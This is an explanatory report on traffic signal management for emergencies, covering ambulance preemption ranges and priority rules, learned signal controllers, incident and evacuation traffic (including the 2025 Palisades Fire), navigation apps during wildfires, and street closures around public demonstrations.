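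The American rules let engineers count the yellow and all-red time towards the pedestrian clearance. This would cut the total to 37 seconds and the distance to about 510 metres, but that is still beyond the range of Abu Dhabi's system.

| Speed of ambulance | Full sequence, 42 seconds | Pedestrian clearance skipped, 27 seconds | Full clearance but no queue, 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 350 m | 225 m | 167 m |
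| 50 km/h | 583 m | 375 m | 278 m |
| 70 km/h | 817 m | 525 m | 389 m |

These distances are slightly too short in practice. They are based on the last car entering the junction just as the ambulance reaches it, but the ambulance would catch up with the slower cars before then and have to brake. A five-second margin would add about 70 metres at 50 km/h.

The table also shows why a fixed range in metres is a crude trigger. An ambulance travelling at only 20 km/h takes 72 seconds to cover 400 metres, so the cross street would wait 30 seconds longer than the full sequence requires. A system with position data can start the sequence 42 seconds before the expected arrival, whatever the ambulance's speed. It could also use the detectors to estimate the queue and start later if the road is clear.

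California requires transmitters to have enough range for the normal yellow and any required clearance intervals to finish before the emergency vehicle arrives. It allows the pedestrian clearance to be shortened. The rule does not cover the queue of cars waiting at the signal. If the pedestrian clearance were skipped, a range of 70 metres would meet the requirement at 50 km/h, but an ambulance could get its green on time and still be stuck behind ten cars.

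However long the range, a green light cannot clear the queue if spillback fills the road beyond the junction or a stopped driverless car blocks the lane.

### Single junctions and whole routes

On streets with a junction every 200 metres, an ambulance that requests a green from 580 metres away has to send the request to the third junction before it has passed the first two. If it turns off at either of them, the third junction has stopped its cross traffic unnecessarily. Long-range preemption therefore works much better when the system knows the ambulance's route.

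A green corridor gives an emergency vehicle green lights along its whole route. If a dispatcher gave an ambulance green at all 15 junctions on a 3 km route as it left, the last cross street would wait over three and a half minutes, and the waits at all 15 would total about 29 minutes. If each junction instead began its yellow 27 seconds before the ambulance arrived, the total would be under seven minutes. Timing each junction to the ambulance's arrival requires continuous position data, whereas an operator can set up the all-at-once corridor by hand.

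Delhi plans to clear a corridor for emergency vehicles one junction at a time. In September 2026, India's cabinet approved a traffic management system for the city at a cost of ₹1,789.52 crore (nearly ₹17.9 billion). In Hindustan Times' *How Delhi’s AI-enabled traffic management system will create green corridors for ambulances*, S. Velmurugan, a former chief scientist of the Central Road Research Institute, explains that a sensor in the vehicle will alert the next signal, which will stay green until the vehicle has passed. The process then repeats at the next junction. He gives 200 to 500 metres as an example of the range, which will depend on the equipment.

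An ambulance travelling at 50 km/h covers 200 metres in 14 seconds, which is less time than the pedestrian clearance alone takes. It covers 500 metres in 36 seconds, enough for the full clearance and a queue of seven cars. The detection range of the chosen equipment, between 200 and 500 metres, will therefore decide whether the system can clear a typical queue. Velmurugan also says that the Delhi Traffic Police and the contractors have yet to decide whether a vehicle outside the detection range gets a corridor. On a congested arterial road, that decision may matter more than how well the adaptive signals perform.

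### Conflicting, repeated and false requests

A fire engine and an ambulance can approach the same junction on crossing streets. The MUTCD recommends an order of priority based largely on how hard each vehicle is to stop: trains, boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, trams, then buses. Fire engines and ambulances share a rank, so the order doesn't determine which goes first in the most likely conflict. Caltrans requires the system to prevent simultaneous preemption from separate approaches, but it doesn't specify which vehicle should get priority either.

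Suppose a fire engine and an ambulance are both due at a junction in 20 seconds on conflicting approaches, and the fire engine gets the green. Once it has passed, the yellow and all-red take 5 seconds and the ten-car queue in front of the ambulance takes another 22 to clear, so the ambulance loses 27 seconds. "First come, first served" is easy to build but ignores how urgent each call is, whereas a dispatch system could rank the calls by urgency. Under either rule, both crews need to know who has the green, and a crew used to preemption may not expect a red.

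An ambulance can also lose its green light. In California, a train's request takes control of the junction at once, even during preemption by an emergency vehicle. If an ambulance's request arrives during the railway sequence, the ambulance has to wait until the sequence ends.

Repeated preemption requests can keep the signals along a street out of coordination. If a preemption leaves a junction 40 seconds out of step on a 90-second cycle, and the controller corrects at most 10 seconds per cycle, recovery takes six minutes. A junction beside a busy hospital that gets a request every five minutes would never get back in step. Cars that used to meet one green after another would keep arriving at reds, and the resulting queues could delay the next ambulance. Caltrans advises that bus priority should not normally occur more than once every other cycle. It understandably sets no such limit for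 emergency vehicles, but a dozen of them can pass through one junction within a few minutes on their way to a large fire. Guaranteeing the cross street a short green between requests would reduce the risk of spillback there, but would somewhat delay the emergency vehicles that follow.

False requests have ordinary causes, such as a crew parking with the emitter running, a siren echoing off a building, or a loud lorry horn triggering a microphone. An infrared beam can also reach several signals along a straight road and turn them all green, even if the vehicle is about to leave that road. A time limit on each green stops a parked vehicle from blocking a street for hours. Position data helps more, because the software can reject a request from a vehicle that is stationary or heading away. Caltrans recommends that the equipment be able to encode identity numbers, which would also let staff trace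 the source of a false request.

An emergency vehicle can also request a green while a signal is restarting after a power cut. The MUTCD advises engineers to avoid misdirecting drivers or pedestrians into the vehicle's path, for example by keeping the signals dark or flashing, or by completing the normal start-up first. The emergency vehicle would then have to cross without a green.

### Fixed rules and learned controllers

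A fixed rule puts the ambulance's time above that of everyone else. An RL controller can weigh the two, with a reward such as

R = −(Σ dᵢ + W · a)

where dᵢ is the delay to each ordinary vehicle, a is the delay to the ambulance, and W is a weight that the designer chooses. In the earlier example, a green would save the ambulance 60 seconds and cost other drivers 600 vehicle-seconds, so the controller helps the ambulance only if W is above 10. At a busier junction where the other drivers would lose four times as much, W has to exceed 40. A designer who settles on 20 gets a controller that clears the way when traffic is light and keeps the ambulance waiting when traffic is heavy. Raising W to 1,000 fixes this, but the controller then behaves almost like the fixed rule, and would hold 40 cars for 20 seconds to save the ambulance a single second.

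*Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Optimal Control Model for Signal Light* describes a controller with separate modes for fairness, priority and emergencies. It chooses the mode from traffic data using fuzzy inference, a method that works with graded descriptions such as "fairly busy". The design performed well against other algorithms on a simulated map of Shaanxi in China, but a city would also need to know how often it chooses the wrong mode when an ambulance is on the way. Linking the ambulance's request directly to the emergency mode would avoid that mistake. *Optimizing Traffic Light Control using Enhanced DQN* (2025) uses a single controller and gives it data on how traffic density and speed vary, in order to reduce waiting times for all vehicles, especially emergency vehicles.

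Some of these methods look better than they should because of what they are compared with. In one simulation of a four-arm junction, a controller trained by Q-learning, a basic RL method, reduced average delay by 80% compared with fixed-time control, and a version that favours buses and emergency vehicles reduced it further. This result is of little use to a city that already has preemption. A more useful study would compare the learned controller with ordinary adaptive control that has a fixed preemption rule, and would report the ambulance's delay separately.

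The case for learning is stronger when the system also chooses the route. The 2025 dissertation *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* introduces EMVLight, a system of many RL agents that share control and combine the ambulance's routing with preemption. The two decisions depend on each other. Suppose an ambulance at 50 km/h can take a 2 km route with 60 seconds of queues or a 2.4 km route with 10 seconds of queues. The journeys take 204 and 183 seconds, so a navigation app would choose the longer route. If early preemption can remove 40 seconds of queuing from the shorter route, that journey takes 164 seconds and becomes the better choice. A fixed rule at each junction cannot find this solution, because it acts only after the driver has chosen a street.

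For now, it is probably sensible to use a fixed rule to guarantee the green at the junction and learned software to advise on the route, the starting time and the recovery. Engineers can inspect the rule and explain it to an ambulance crew. A learned controller's training would still need to include preemptions, because the controller resumes control with an unusually long queue on the cross street and an empty main road. The T-REX tests showed that some learned controllers perform badly in conditions absent from their training.

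### What cities can measure

It is easier to establish how much clearing the way could help than how much it does help. The EMVLight dissertation reports that New York's average response time for medical emergencies rose from 7.89 minutes in 2014 to 14.27 minutes in 2024. It gives the increase as 72%, but the two figures give 81%. It attributes more than half of the delays to ambulance travel time. If that share applies to the increase of 6.4 minutes, travel accounts for at least 3.2 minutes of it. Better signals cannot reduce delays from other causes. Even a small saving would matter to some patients, since the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% with each minute.

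Abu Dhabi introduced the signal system in 2025. In May 2026, officials said that a large number of ambulances, fire engines and police patrols now had it, and that it was designed to shorten response times without disrupting other road users, but they gave no figures for response times. They also reported that speeding's share of traffic accidents had fallen from 15% to 9% since 2019. The system is too recent to explain most of that drop.

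Delhi could produce better evidence because it plans to build in stages. The police proposal of February 2026 put five corridors and 250 adaptive junctions in the first 12 months, then seven more corridors and 222 more junctions by month 18. The approved plan covers 42 corridors in 24 months, which leaves 30 for the final stage if the earlier figures still hold. For about a year, the police could compare ambulance journeys on equipped corridors with those on similar roads not yet equipped. A before-and-after comparison would be less useful because the adaptive signals, new enforcement cameras and preemption would all arrive together. The schedule may slip. Officers told Hindustan Times that the authorities first proposed an integrated system in 2008.

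Richmond, Virginia, is fitting an Econolite satellite-positioning system to its fire engines and regional buses by the spring of 2027, using a $1.9 million federal grant that the city is matching. Fire engines will get preemption, and buses will get priority under certain conditions. The first phase leaves out ambulances and police cars, which the city attributes to the available funding and its approach to introducing the technology, according to Mass Transit. The city may add them later.

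Chip Decker, who runs the Richmond Ambulance Authority, objects that including ambulances "just makes sense". His crews average 23 mph and cannot influence the signals, although neighbouring counties have used infrared transmitters since the 1990s. He says they switch off their emergency lights at a red light and wait for green, to avoid pushing other drivers into the junction. A 5 km journey takes 8.1 minutes at 23 mph and would take 6.7 minutes if preemption raised the average to 28 mph.

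An evaluator can use the ambulances as a comparison group. Suppose fire engines' average travel time on the equipped streets falls from 6.0 to 5.2 minutes, while that of ambulances falls from 7.0 to 6.8. The 0.2 minutes that both saved probably come from lighter traffic or better signal timing, which leaves 0.6 minutes as the estimated effect of preemption. An ambulance that follows a fire engine to the same call would benefit from the same green lights, making preemption look less effective than it is. An ambulance on a cross street would bias the estimate the other way, because the signals could not detect it and would hold it at red for the fire engine.

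## Responding to major crashes and evacuations

When a crash closes a lane for half an hour or more, the queue can fill whole streets, and control-room staff have to manage the surrounding district as well as the junction. A green light does not help an ambulance if the street beyond it is full. An evacuation puts a similar strain on every road out of an area at once, and people have to get out by a deadline.

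### How a blocked lane spreads

Suppose a crash closes one of two lanes on a main road, 300 metres beyond a signal. Each hour, 1,200 cars pass the signal but only 900 get past the crash in the open lane, so the queue grows by five cars a minute. At seven metres per car, the two lanes hold about 86 cars and fill up after 17 minutes.

Spillback then reaches the junction and blocks even cross traffic that isn't joining the main road. If ten cars a minute arrive on the cross street and none get through, a single lane 200 metres long fills in under three minutes. Once queues extend all the way around a block, each one blocks another, and no signal timing can clear them. Staff have to get cars out at the edges before those in the middle can move.

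Drivers who reroute can stop this process or just move it to another street. If 300 drivers an hour leave the main road, the queue there stops growing. But if the parallel street has room for only 200 more an hour, a new queue forms there, and that street is probably narrower, with shorter blocks.

### The order of the response

The first priority is getting emergency vehicles to the scene. The road beyond a crash is usually emptier than the road behind it, so an ambulance may arrive sooner from that side if police hold back oncoming traffic. The control room can keep one approach clear by keeping signals red for traffic that would fill it. Fire engines without an assignment should wait away from the roads that other people need.

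Staff then hold traffic back upstream. In the example, 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle lets 1,200 cars an hour through in two lanes. Cutting the green to 22.5 seconds lets 900 through, which is as many as the open lane can take, so the queue behind the crash stops growing. The five surplus cars a minute wait further back and add up to 200 over 40 minutes, or 700 metres of two-lane queue. Staff would have to spread them over about three streets and avoid any with a fire station or a level crossing. This keeps the cross streets moving, although the held drivers gain little.

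Signals along a diversion route need extra green time before the diverted traffic arrives. Another 300 cars an hour in a single lane require about 15 more seconds of green in each 90-second cycle. Every signal along the route needs this increase, because a single junction left on its old timings becomes the new bottleneck.

Drivers should hear about the route only then. PIARC describes dynamic route guidance as an optimisation problem in which software chooses what share of traffic to send each way at each diversion point, for example to minimise total travel time. The advice reaches drivers through broadcasts, roadside signs and in-car devices, but their compliance is hard to control. The right share here is 25%, and if a sign persuaded 60%, it would send 720 cars an hour to a street retimed for 300. Warning drivers about the queue can also help prevent secondary incidents. PIARC credits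 active traffic management on motorways with 40% to 50% fewer of them, although those systems also change speed limits and open the hard shoulder, which most city streets do not have.

The plan also needs regular review. According to PIARC, systems that calculate signal plans from live data typically renew them every three to five minutes, and in that time 15 to 25 more cars join the queue in the example. Staff should also keep the plan in place after the tow truck leaves. If the main road then has a green light 45% of the time, it carries 1,620 cars an hour while 1,200 arrive, so the 200 held cars take nearly half an hour to clear.

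### Who chooses the plan

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten plan | Engineers, police and fire crews can check and rehearse it | It covers only the closures that somebody foresaw |
| Software recommends, an operator approves | It fits current queues, and a person can reject it | It takes up staff time when staff are busiest |
| Software acts by itself | It is fast and works at night or during many events at once | A false alarm or a bad diversion reaches the street unchecked |

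Prewritten plans suit tunnels, bridges and stadiums, where the same few closures recur. Elsewhere, closures can combine in too many ways to write a plan for each. A district with 40 main streets needs 40 plans for single closures and another 780 for every possible pair, and each may need different signal timings in the morning, at midday and in the evening.

Decision support software calculates a plan for the closure at hand and presents it to an operator. Intertraffic argues for keeping the operator. A closure requires decisions about how long it should last, whether to protect residential streets from cut-through traffic, and what to do if the diversion jams too. An experienced operator may also know things that no database records, such as that a route is unusable when a school lets out. Someone also has to be accountable for a decision that causes harm, although responsibility remains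 unclear when an operator has merely approved the software's proposal.

Approval takes little time in a typical crash. If it takes 50 seconds, as confirming an alert did in the M25 radar trial, about four more cars join the example queue. A wrong diversion can do far more damage. Approval is a weaker safeguard when 30 recommendations arrive in half an hour, because an operator with a minute for each is unlikely to check them properly. A sensible division would let software make small, reversible changes by itself, such as trimming upstream green by a few seconds for ten minutes, and require approval for closures and diversions. In practice, automatic action and human approval already overlap. The Tees Valley system, for example, chooses automatically among approved playbooks.

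Learned software has yet to show its value here outside simulation. That includes Wei and Yang's language model and the controller trained for recovery.

### Clearing an area before a deadline

In an evacuation, a driver who waits 40 minutes and still gets out in time has lost little, so the aim is to empty the area before the danger arrives. Engineers can estimate how long that takes:

T = N / (L · s · g)

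where N is the number of vehicles, L the number of lanes, s the saturation flow of each lane and g the share of time the signal is green. Two lanes at 1,800 vehicles an hour with 45% green carry 1,620 an hour, so 5,000 vehicles need 3.1 hours. With 80% green they need 1.7 hours.

This delays traffic on the side streets. The table is based on a 90-second cycle with 10 seconds of yellow and all-red, and a one-lane side street from which 500 more vehicles have to evacuate through the same junction.

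| Green for main road | Time for 5,000 vehicles | Green left for side street | Time for its 500 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.1 hours | 40 seconds | 38 minutes |
| 60% | 2.3 hours | 26 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 80% | 1.7 hours | 8 seconds | 3.1 hours |

If the fire is two and a half hours away, 60% green gets everybody out, whereas holding 80% throughout leaves about 100 vehicles on the side street. If the fire is only two hours away, 60% green would not clear the main road in time. Staff could instead run 80% until the main road empties and then give the side street its 40 seconds back, so that the side street clears just after the two-hour mark. Eight seconds is also too short for anyone to cross a wide main road on foot, so pedestrians would need a longer cycle or an officer to stop the cars.

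Incoming fire engines and evacuating cars can delay each other. If 20 engines cross the outbound stream one at a time and each takes 30 seconds of its green, they hold up 600 evacuating cars and add about 12 minutes to the evacuation. Sending the engines in convoys would cause less delay. An engine travelling up the evacuation road itself needs the inbound lanes, and green lights cannot help it if evacuating drivers have filled them.

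The formula gives a best case because it assumes a steady queue at the stop line, no crashes or stalled cars, and an exit road that can absorb everything the signal releases. After the Camp fire destroyed the Californian town of Paradise in 2018, the town modelled an evacuation time of over five hours under ideal conditions, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Questions over Los Angeles’ unpublished wildfire evacuation analysis*. The town used this result to win funding to widen roads and connect dead ends. The Los Angeles planning department, by contrast, keeps details of its evacuation routes private because it fears terrorist attacks.

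### The Palisades Fire, 7 January 2025

Pacific Palisades is a hillside district of Los Angeles with few roads out. Palisades Drive runs down from the Highlands to Sunset Boulevard, which leads east towards the city and west to the Pacific Coast Highway. The table combines times from the Los Angeles Fire Department's *Palisades Fire After-Action Review Report* (2025) with vehicle speeds from *Learning from the Palisades Fire*, in which the traffic-data company INRIX presents an analysis by University of Maryland researchers.

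| Time | Emergency response | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10:29 | First emergency call | Much like a normal morning |
| 10:44 | Commander requests police and transport staff for traffic control, and tells engines to gather at Sunset and Palisades Drive | |
| 11:00 | | Eastbound Sunset begins to slow |
| 11:12 | Phone alert tells residents to prepare for a possible evacuation | Slow all the way to Temescal Canyon Road by 11:15 |
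| 11:25 | Commander requests evacuation of the whole area, but asks the dispatcher to wait before deciding between an order and a warning | |
| 11:35 | Engines cannot get up Palisades Drive | Cars fill its lanes in both directions |
| 11:45 | | Eastbound Sunset down to 8 mph |
| 12:07 | First evacuation order | |
| 14:15 | Decision to clear cars with a bulldozer | Trips on part of Sunset take 40 to 50 minutes |

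Detection was fast, but the first evacuation order was delayed. An AI camera network recorded smoke at 10:30, about a minute after the first call, and one fire crew used the cameras to confirm what it had seen and join the response. Residents could see the fire and left without waiting for instructions, so the roads had been slowing for over an hour when the order went out. A Los Angeles Times analysis by Gutierrez and Potts also found gridlock on major escape routes before any order.

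The department acknowledges in its review that the gathering point for fire engines lay directly in the path of people leaving the Highlands and a neighbouring community. Protecting access is usually the first step in a response, but the commander did not name closing Palisades Drive to inbound traffic as the police's priority until 11:52, when cars had already filled both sides of the road.

Drivers converging on one route mattered about as much as the number of cars. Between noon and 13:00, 59% more vehicles than usual left the area, and the share of them trying to use Sunset rose from 26% to 43%. Together, these increases raised estimated traffic on Sunset to about 2.6 times its normal level. The figures are based on a sample, and University of Maryland's *UMD Research Sheds Light on Palisades Fire Pileups* explains that the tools use positions reported by connected vehicles and readings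 from highway sensors. Speed data for one western stretch of Sunset, where conditions were worst, stopped at 15:15 because traffic there was too slow.

A presidential visit had tied up all the police department's on-duty motorcycle officers, who might have been able to weave through the jam, according to Firehouse's *LAPD*, a press account of the department's after-action report. Officers stopped knocking on doors because they had no protective equipment. The fire and police departments did not set up a unified command at first, so police decided where to send officers based on emergency calls. According to the fire department, the first police representatives at the command post did not know the evacuation maps well, and the newest maps left out choke points that older ones had shown. Haskell (2026), in *Chaotic evacuation, traffic control during Palisades Fire was a 'huge miss'*, quotes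 the district's councillor, Traci Park, as saying that even where traffic officers were present, their protocols did not work for the volume of vehicles.

When flames reached the road, officers told drivers to leave their cars and walk towards the coast. The police review defends this decision because the drivers were in danger and some cars later burned, but the abandoned cars left fire engines stuck. On the day, Los Angeles Times' *Palisades residents face traffic gridlock, panic as fire blazes through community* (2025) reported that bulldozers were pushing aside roughly 30 vehicles, while BBC's *Fire department bulldozer heads down Sunset Boulevard* put the number at nearly 200. The figures may refer to different times or stretches of road. A firefighter told reporters that drivers had taken their keys. Telling drivers to leave their keys in the car takes almost no effort and could have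 let crews move some of the cars sooner.

Much less is known about how the signals were run on 7 January. The City of Los Angeles' *Wednesday Evening Update* reports that on the following day, 8 January, the city's signal control centre was adjusting timings in and around the evacuation area while crews repaired damaged signals, but it gives no timings or results. Longer green lights would probably have had a limited effect on 7 January. By 13:00 traffic had slowed to 12 mph on the Pacific Coast Highway and 7 mph on a link towards Santa Monica, so cars released from one junction would soon have joined the next queue.

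More time to evacuate would have helped more. At 10:46 a helicopter coordinator estimated that the fire would threaten buildings within 20 minutes. A junction with two outbound lanes and 80% green passes 960 cars in that time. Even so, evacuation staff helped over 30,000 residents get out during the incident, and Park called it a miracle that nobody died in the evacuation. The fire department now recommends issuing evacuation instructions within minutes of any vegetation fire, choosing in advance where engines will wait, and checking whether high-risk neighbourhoods have two ways out.

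Problems with warnings extended beyond the city. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which Los Angeles County commissioned, covers the Palisades Fire and the Eaton Fire, which broke out the same evening. According to Associated Press' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025), the review concluded that outdated alert policies and a lack of resources delayed evacuation warnings. Zones next to an area under an evacuation order now get a warning when the order is issued, which should spread departures over a longer period.

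During the evacuation, officials drew zones in Genasys, a mapping system that police found efficient once they knew it, but many were using it for the first time. The public could also see a second map that looked different, and staff lost time keeping the two consistent. INRIX has since located abandoned cars by searching vehicle traces for trips that ended and never resumed, and the locations match news reports. To do this during an evacuation, the software would have to distinguish abandoned cars from those that had been stuck for 20 minutes.

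### Navigation apps and fires

A navigation app usually looks for the fastest route, and an evacuated street has no traffic. Suppose that during a wildfire, a jammed motorway takes 50 minutes and a canyon road takes 20 because everyone has fled the canyon. Unless the app has information about the fire, it will recommend the canyon road.

In December 2017, when the Skirball and Creek fires closed roads around Los Angeles, drivers accused several navigation apps of sending them toward the fires. International Business Times' *Waze, Google Maps Send California Residents Straight Into Wildfires* (2017) quotes posts saying that Waze, Google Maps and Apple Maps had offered routes through burning areas. KREM's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) attributes the routes to the streets being empty of traffic, and LAist adds that the apps had received no data on evacuation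 zone boundaries. MyNewsLA reported that a city councillor, Paul Koretz, introduced a motion that week blaming the apps for guiding drivers into evacuation areas and causing congestion on streets that officials wanted closed.

Waze and its owner, Google, replied by describing their corrections. A Waze spokesperson, quoted in HotHardware's *Google's Waze Navigation Rerouting AI Directed Drivers Through Raging California Wildfires*, said staff had "worked really hard Wednesday afternoon" to update its maps. On Thursday, Waze announced that it had marked 110 closures and 16 shelters with help from the city's transport department and volunteers. By Friday afternoon, Waze told Inverse, it had marked about 443 road segments as closed and listed 22 shelters. Google told Slate that it used both algorithms and manual methods to account for emergency closures.

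These replies show that the maps improved over several days, but not how many drivers followed a dangerous route. The claim is still credible because the drivers' accounts fit how the apps choose routes. LAist also notes that a user's hazard report did not always change the route Waze recommended, so drivers could not reliably fix the problem themselves.

A better safeguard is for the authorities to send navigation apps the boundary of each evacuation zone in machine-readable form. The apps should not route anyone into the zone, but should still guide residents out. If an app deletes the closed streets from its map, people inside the zone lose their directions out.

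By 2025 the apps had more information. Google says it displayed fire boundaries in Search and Maps during that year's Los Angeles fires, and road closures and shelters in Google Maps and Waze. But the apps can show an official closure only after someone declares it, and on 7 January the first evacuation order came 67 minutes after Sunset Boulevard began to slow.

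## Managing traffic around public demonstrations

Signals are timed for open streets, but a demonstration fills those streets with people who usually have a legal right to be there. The crowd moves at walking pace and may leave its announced route. Traffic engineers often do not decide which streets close. In Washington, the District Department of Transportation (DDOT) handles permits and traffic control plans for most street events, but police issue the permits for parades, according to DDOT's *Special Events*. Control-room staff then have to retime signals and divert buses in response to police decisions, which are sometimes made on the spot.

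### Notice, and the power to change a route

British law gives the traffic control room time to prepare for a march. *Processions and Assemblies*, the part of the Public Order Act 1986 that covers marches, requires organisers to give police the date, starting time, proposed route and an organiser's name and address, normally at least six clear days ahead. The duty does not apply if advance notice is not reasonably practicable, such as when a march forms within hours of a news event.

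The notified route is only a proposal, because London's Metropolitan Police can set conditions on a march's route, duration, and start and finish times, either beforehand or through the senior officer present. One march in 2024 could not leave Russell Square before 13:30. That condition is of limited use for timing signals, because a march that set off at 14:00 would also have complied. At a junction 1,800 metres along the route, the front could have arrived at 14:00 or at 14:30, depending on when it left.

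Washington's rules are more permissive. Under the city's code, published by the D.C. Council, it is not an offence to march in the street without giving notice or having an approved plan. One purpose of notice is to let police and other agencies provide traffic control. Another section of the code directs police to handle an assembly without an approved plan in substantially the same way as one with a plan, as far as public safety allows. They may not disperse it solely because it lacks a plan, but they may take into account that short notice has left them less able to organise. Traffic engineers there therefore cannot assume that police will soon clear a march that has no approved plan.

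### A march and a side street in numbers

Here is an invented march of 5,000 people on a street 10 metres wide. At one person per square metre, they form a column 500 metres long. The time it takes to pass a junction is

t = N / (ρ · w · v)

where N is the number of people, ρ the number per square metre, w the width of the column and v its walking speed. At 1 metre a second, t is 5,000 / (1 × 10 × 1), or 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. A side street with 600 vehicles an hour gathers 83 cars in that time. At seven metres each, they form a queue of about 580 metres in one lane, long enough to block two more junctions if there is one every 200 metres.

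An ordinary pedestrian phase is too short for a crowd of this size. With 30 seconds of walking time in every 90-second cycle, 300 people would cross each time. The march would need 17 phases and over 24 minutes, and it would be split into 17 groups with cars driving between them. Whenever the signal stopped one group, the people behind would keep walking into those who had stopped.

The closure time also depends on more than attendance:

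| March | Length of column | Time to pass | Cars held | Queue in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 people | 500 m | 8 minutes | 83 | 580 m |
| 5,000, spread out to one per two square metres | 1,000 m | 17 minutes | 167 | 1,170 m |
| 5,000, walking at half the speed | 500 m | 17 minutes | 167 | 1,170 m |
| 20,000 people | 2,000 m | 33 minutes | 333 | 2,330 m |

Marches tend to stretch out and slow down, so a time estimate made at the start is likely to be too short. Control-room staff can improve the estimate by noting when the front and the tail pass each junction. If the tail passes one junction at 14:24 and is moving at 1 metre a second, it should clear the next, 400 metres further on, at about 14:31.

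A march that holds up a side street for about eight minutes can disrupt it for 25, because the queue takes time to clear after the march has passed. If the side street normally has a green half the time, 15 cars a minute leave while 10 more arrive, so a queue of 83 cars takes nearly 17 minutes to clear. A continuous green would clear it in about four minutes, but would stop traffic on the street that has just reopened.

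### Following a notified march

Once the police have settled the route, they publish the closures. For two marches on 16 May 2026, the Metropolitan Police issued a map, and Vauxhall One, a local business group, warned that Westminster and Waterloo Bridges would probably close for parts of the day. In Seoul, the public may learn of closures much later. The Financial News' *Large Rallies and Easter Events in Central Seoul Tomorrow; Heavy Traffic Expected* (2026) reports that police announced a 24-hour closure of part of Sejong-daero, a main road in the centre, the day before it began. Police may know about a march before they publicise it, so a control room that relies on public announcements has less time to prepare.

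Police can close the whole route at once or close each junction only as the march approaches. The hypothetical march would take nearly 42 minutes to clear a 2 km route. Closing the whole route for that time would hold up 417 vehicles on each side street that carries 600 an hour. If police closed each junction five minutes before the march arrived and reopened it two minutes after the tail had passed, each closure would last about 15 minutes and hold up 153 vehicles. This rolling closure needs more officers or faster communication, and a single missed message could let vehicles into the crowd.

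It also makes diversions harder to arrange. In a 2008 notice, *Central London traffic disruption expected on 23 January*, Transport for London (TfL), which runs the city's main roads and buses, said it could not install fixed diversions for a march from Park Lane to Millbank because the march would be moving all day. TfL advised drivers to go around the central zone where cameras enforce a daily charge. Anyone who entered the zone because of the diversions and received a penalty would have to appeal. TfL evidently expected that drivers might be fined automatically for avoiding a closed road.

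Signal engineers can prepare timings for a march they have been notified of, but should start them when an officer reports the front of the march, not at a scheduled time. If the march runs 20 minutes late, a plan started on schedule holds up traffic for an empty street and then returns to normal as the marchers arrive. The plan should also take the closed approaches out of the signal cycle, because vehicle detectors can register a street full of people as empty. Moving 600 cars an hour to a parallel street requires about 30 more seconds of green in each 90-second cycle, by the arithmetic used earlier for diversions. Few streets have that much to spare, so staff would probably have to spread the cars over several streets.

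Drivers have to turn off before they reach the back of the queue. For rallies of tens of thousands of people in December 2024, Seoul's police planned to post traffic officers well away from the site to divert vehicles around it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Large-scale Rally This Weekend... Traffic Congestion Expected Around Yeouido Area*. In the example, the last driver in the queue would have to travel 580 metres to reach officers posted at the junction itself. Seoul's police also change the direction of some lanes near large rallies, as The Asia Business Daily's *Large-Scale Rally in Downtown Seoul on Sunday... Traffic Congestion Expected* reports. This provides road space, which longer green lights cannot do, but someone has to make sure each lane is empty before its direction changes.

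Bus drivers need even earlier warning, since they may be unable to turn around once they reach the closure. In *Travel disruption expected in Battersea and Nine Elms this Saturday*, Wandsworth Council expected bus diversions along the whole route of a 2024 march from Hyde Park to the American embassy in London. Buses that have signal priority on their usual streets may lose it on the diversion unless staff extend it there.

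Seoul has partly automated the exchange of information. Its traffic control centre, TOPIS, combines data from buses, cameras, the police and other sources, according to Seoul TOPIS's *TOPIS Introduction*. *TOPIS* (Ko and Lee, 2014) describes a system that automatically alerts police stations, bus operators and the public to emergencies on the city's roads. This is a city's description of its own system, and it does not report how quickly the alerts work during a rally.

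Preemption can give an ambulance a green light across the route of a march, but the marchers will still be in its way. If stewards stop the people behind a junction while those ahead keep walking at 1 metre a second, a 10-metre gap opens in ten seconds. An ambulance 6 metres long, moving at 2 metres a second, gets through in another eight. Driving around the tail of the march, with a detour of 400 metres each way, would take about a minute and a half at 30 km/h. Opening a gap is faster if the crowd has room to stop safely and the ambulance can reach the junction, but a 580-metre queue on a single-lane side street could block it. Holding cars further back therefore protects ambulance access as well as the junctions.

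Reopening roads also takes planning. Wandsworth Council said police asked demonstrators on a separate 2024 march from Whitehall to the embassy to finish at 16:00 and put away all equipment by 17:00. For the march from Hyde Park, the council expected most people to leave through the Vauxhall Cross transport interchange, so demand for pedestrian crossings there would be heaviest as the crowd went home. Restoring the normal signal timings as soon as the road was empty could leave thousands of people waiting at a crossing with a ten-second green. Staff also have to tell bus operators and navigation services that each street is open, or traffic will keep avoiding it.

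### When nobody has filed a route

When a demonstration starts without notice, traffic managers usually first hear about it from an officer, a bus driver or a camera operator. Even when police have a plan, they may need to close other streets. In one traffic advisory, Washington's Metropolitan Police Department listed planned closures, warned of possible intermittent closures elsewhere downtown, and said that any decision to close a street would depend on public safety.

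Several groups called a protest in San Francisco for 8 June 2025 against US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Mission Local (2025) reports that a crowd gathered outside ICE's offices on Sansome Street at about 18:00. The crowd moved towards a police line at Jackson Street, and after a standoff of about 40 minutes, police declared an unlawful assembly at 19:33. They then pushed people down Sansome Street block by block. By 20:30 most had left the area around the offices, but others had spread across downtown, and some pulled rubbish bins into the road. The regional rail operator closed Embarcadero station at around 21:00 and had trains running normally there by 21:50. Arrests elsewhere continued into the night, and police loaded the last people into vans at about 02:00.

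Mayor Daniel Lurie estimated that the crowd peaked at around 400 people, according to KTVU's *San Francisco police arrest nearly 150 during anti-ICE demonstrations* (2025). By the formula above, 400 people walking in a column would pass a junction in 40 seconds. But the police operation, the damage and the scattering of the crowd disrupted the streets for hours, so a head count would have been almost useless for predicting the effect on traffic.

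An unplanned demonstration needs a wider closure than a planned demonstration because nobody knows which way the crowd will turn. People walking at 1 metre a second can cover 300 metres in the five minutes that some systems take to update their signal plans. If staff set the boundary only one block from the crowd, people may cross it before the new timings start. A boundary 300 metres out is safer but affects many more drivers, and staff have to move it as the crowd moves.

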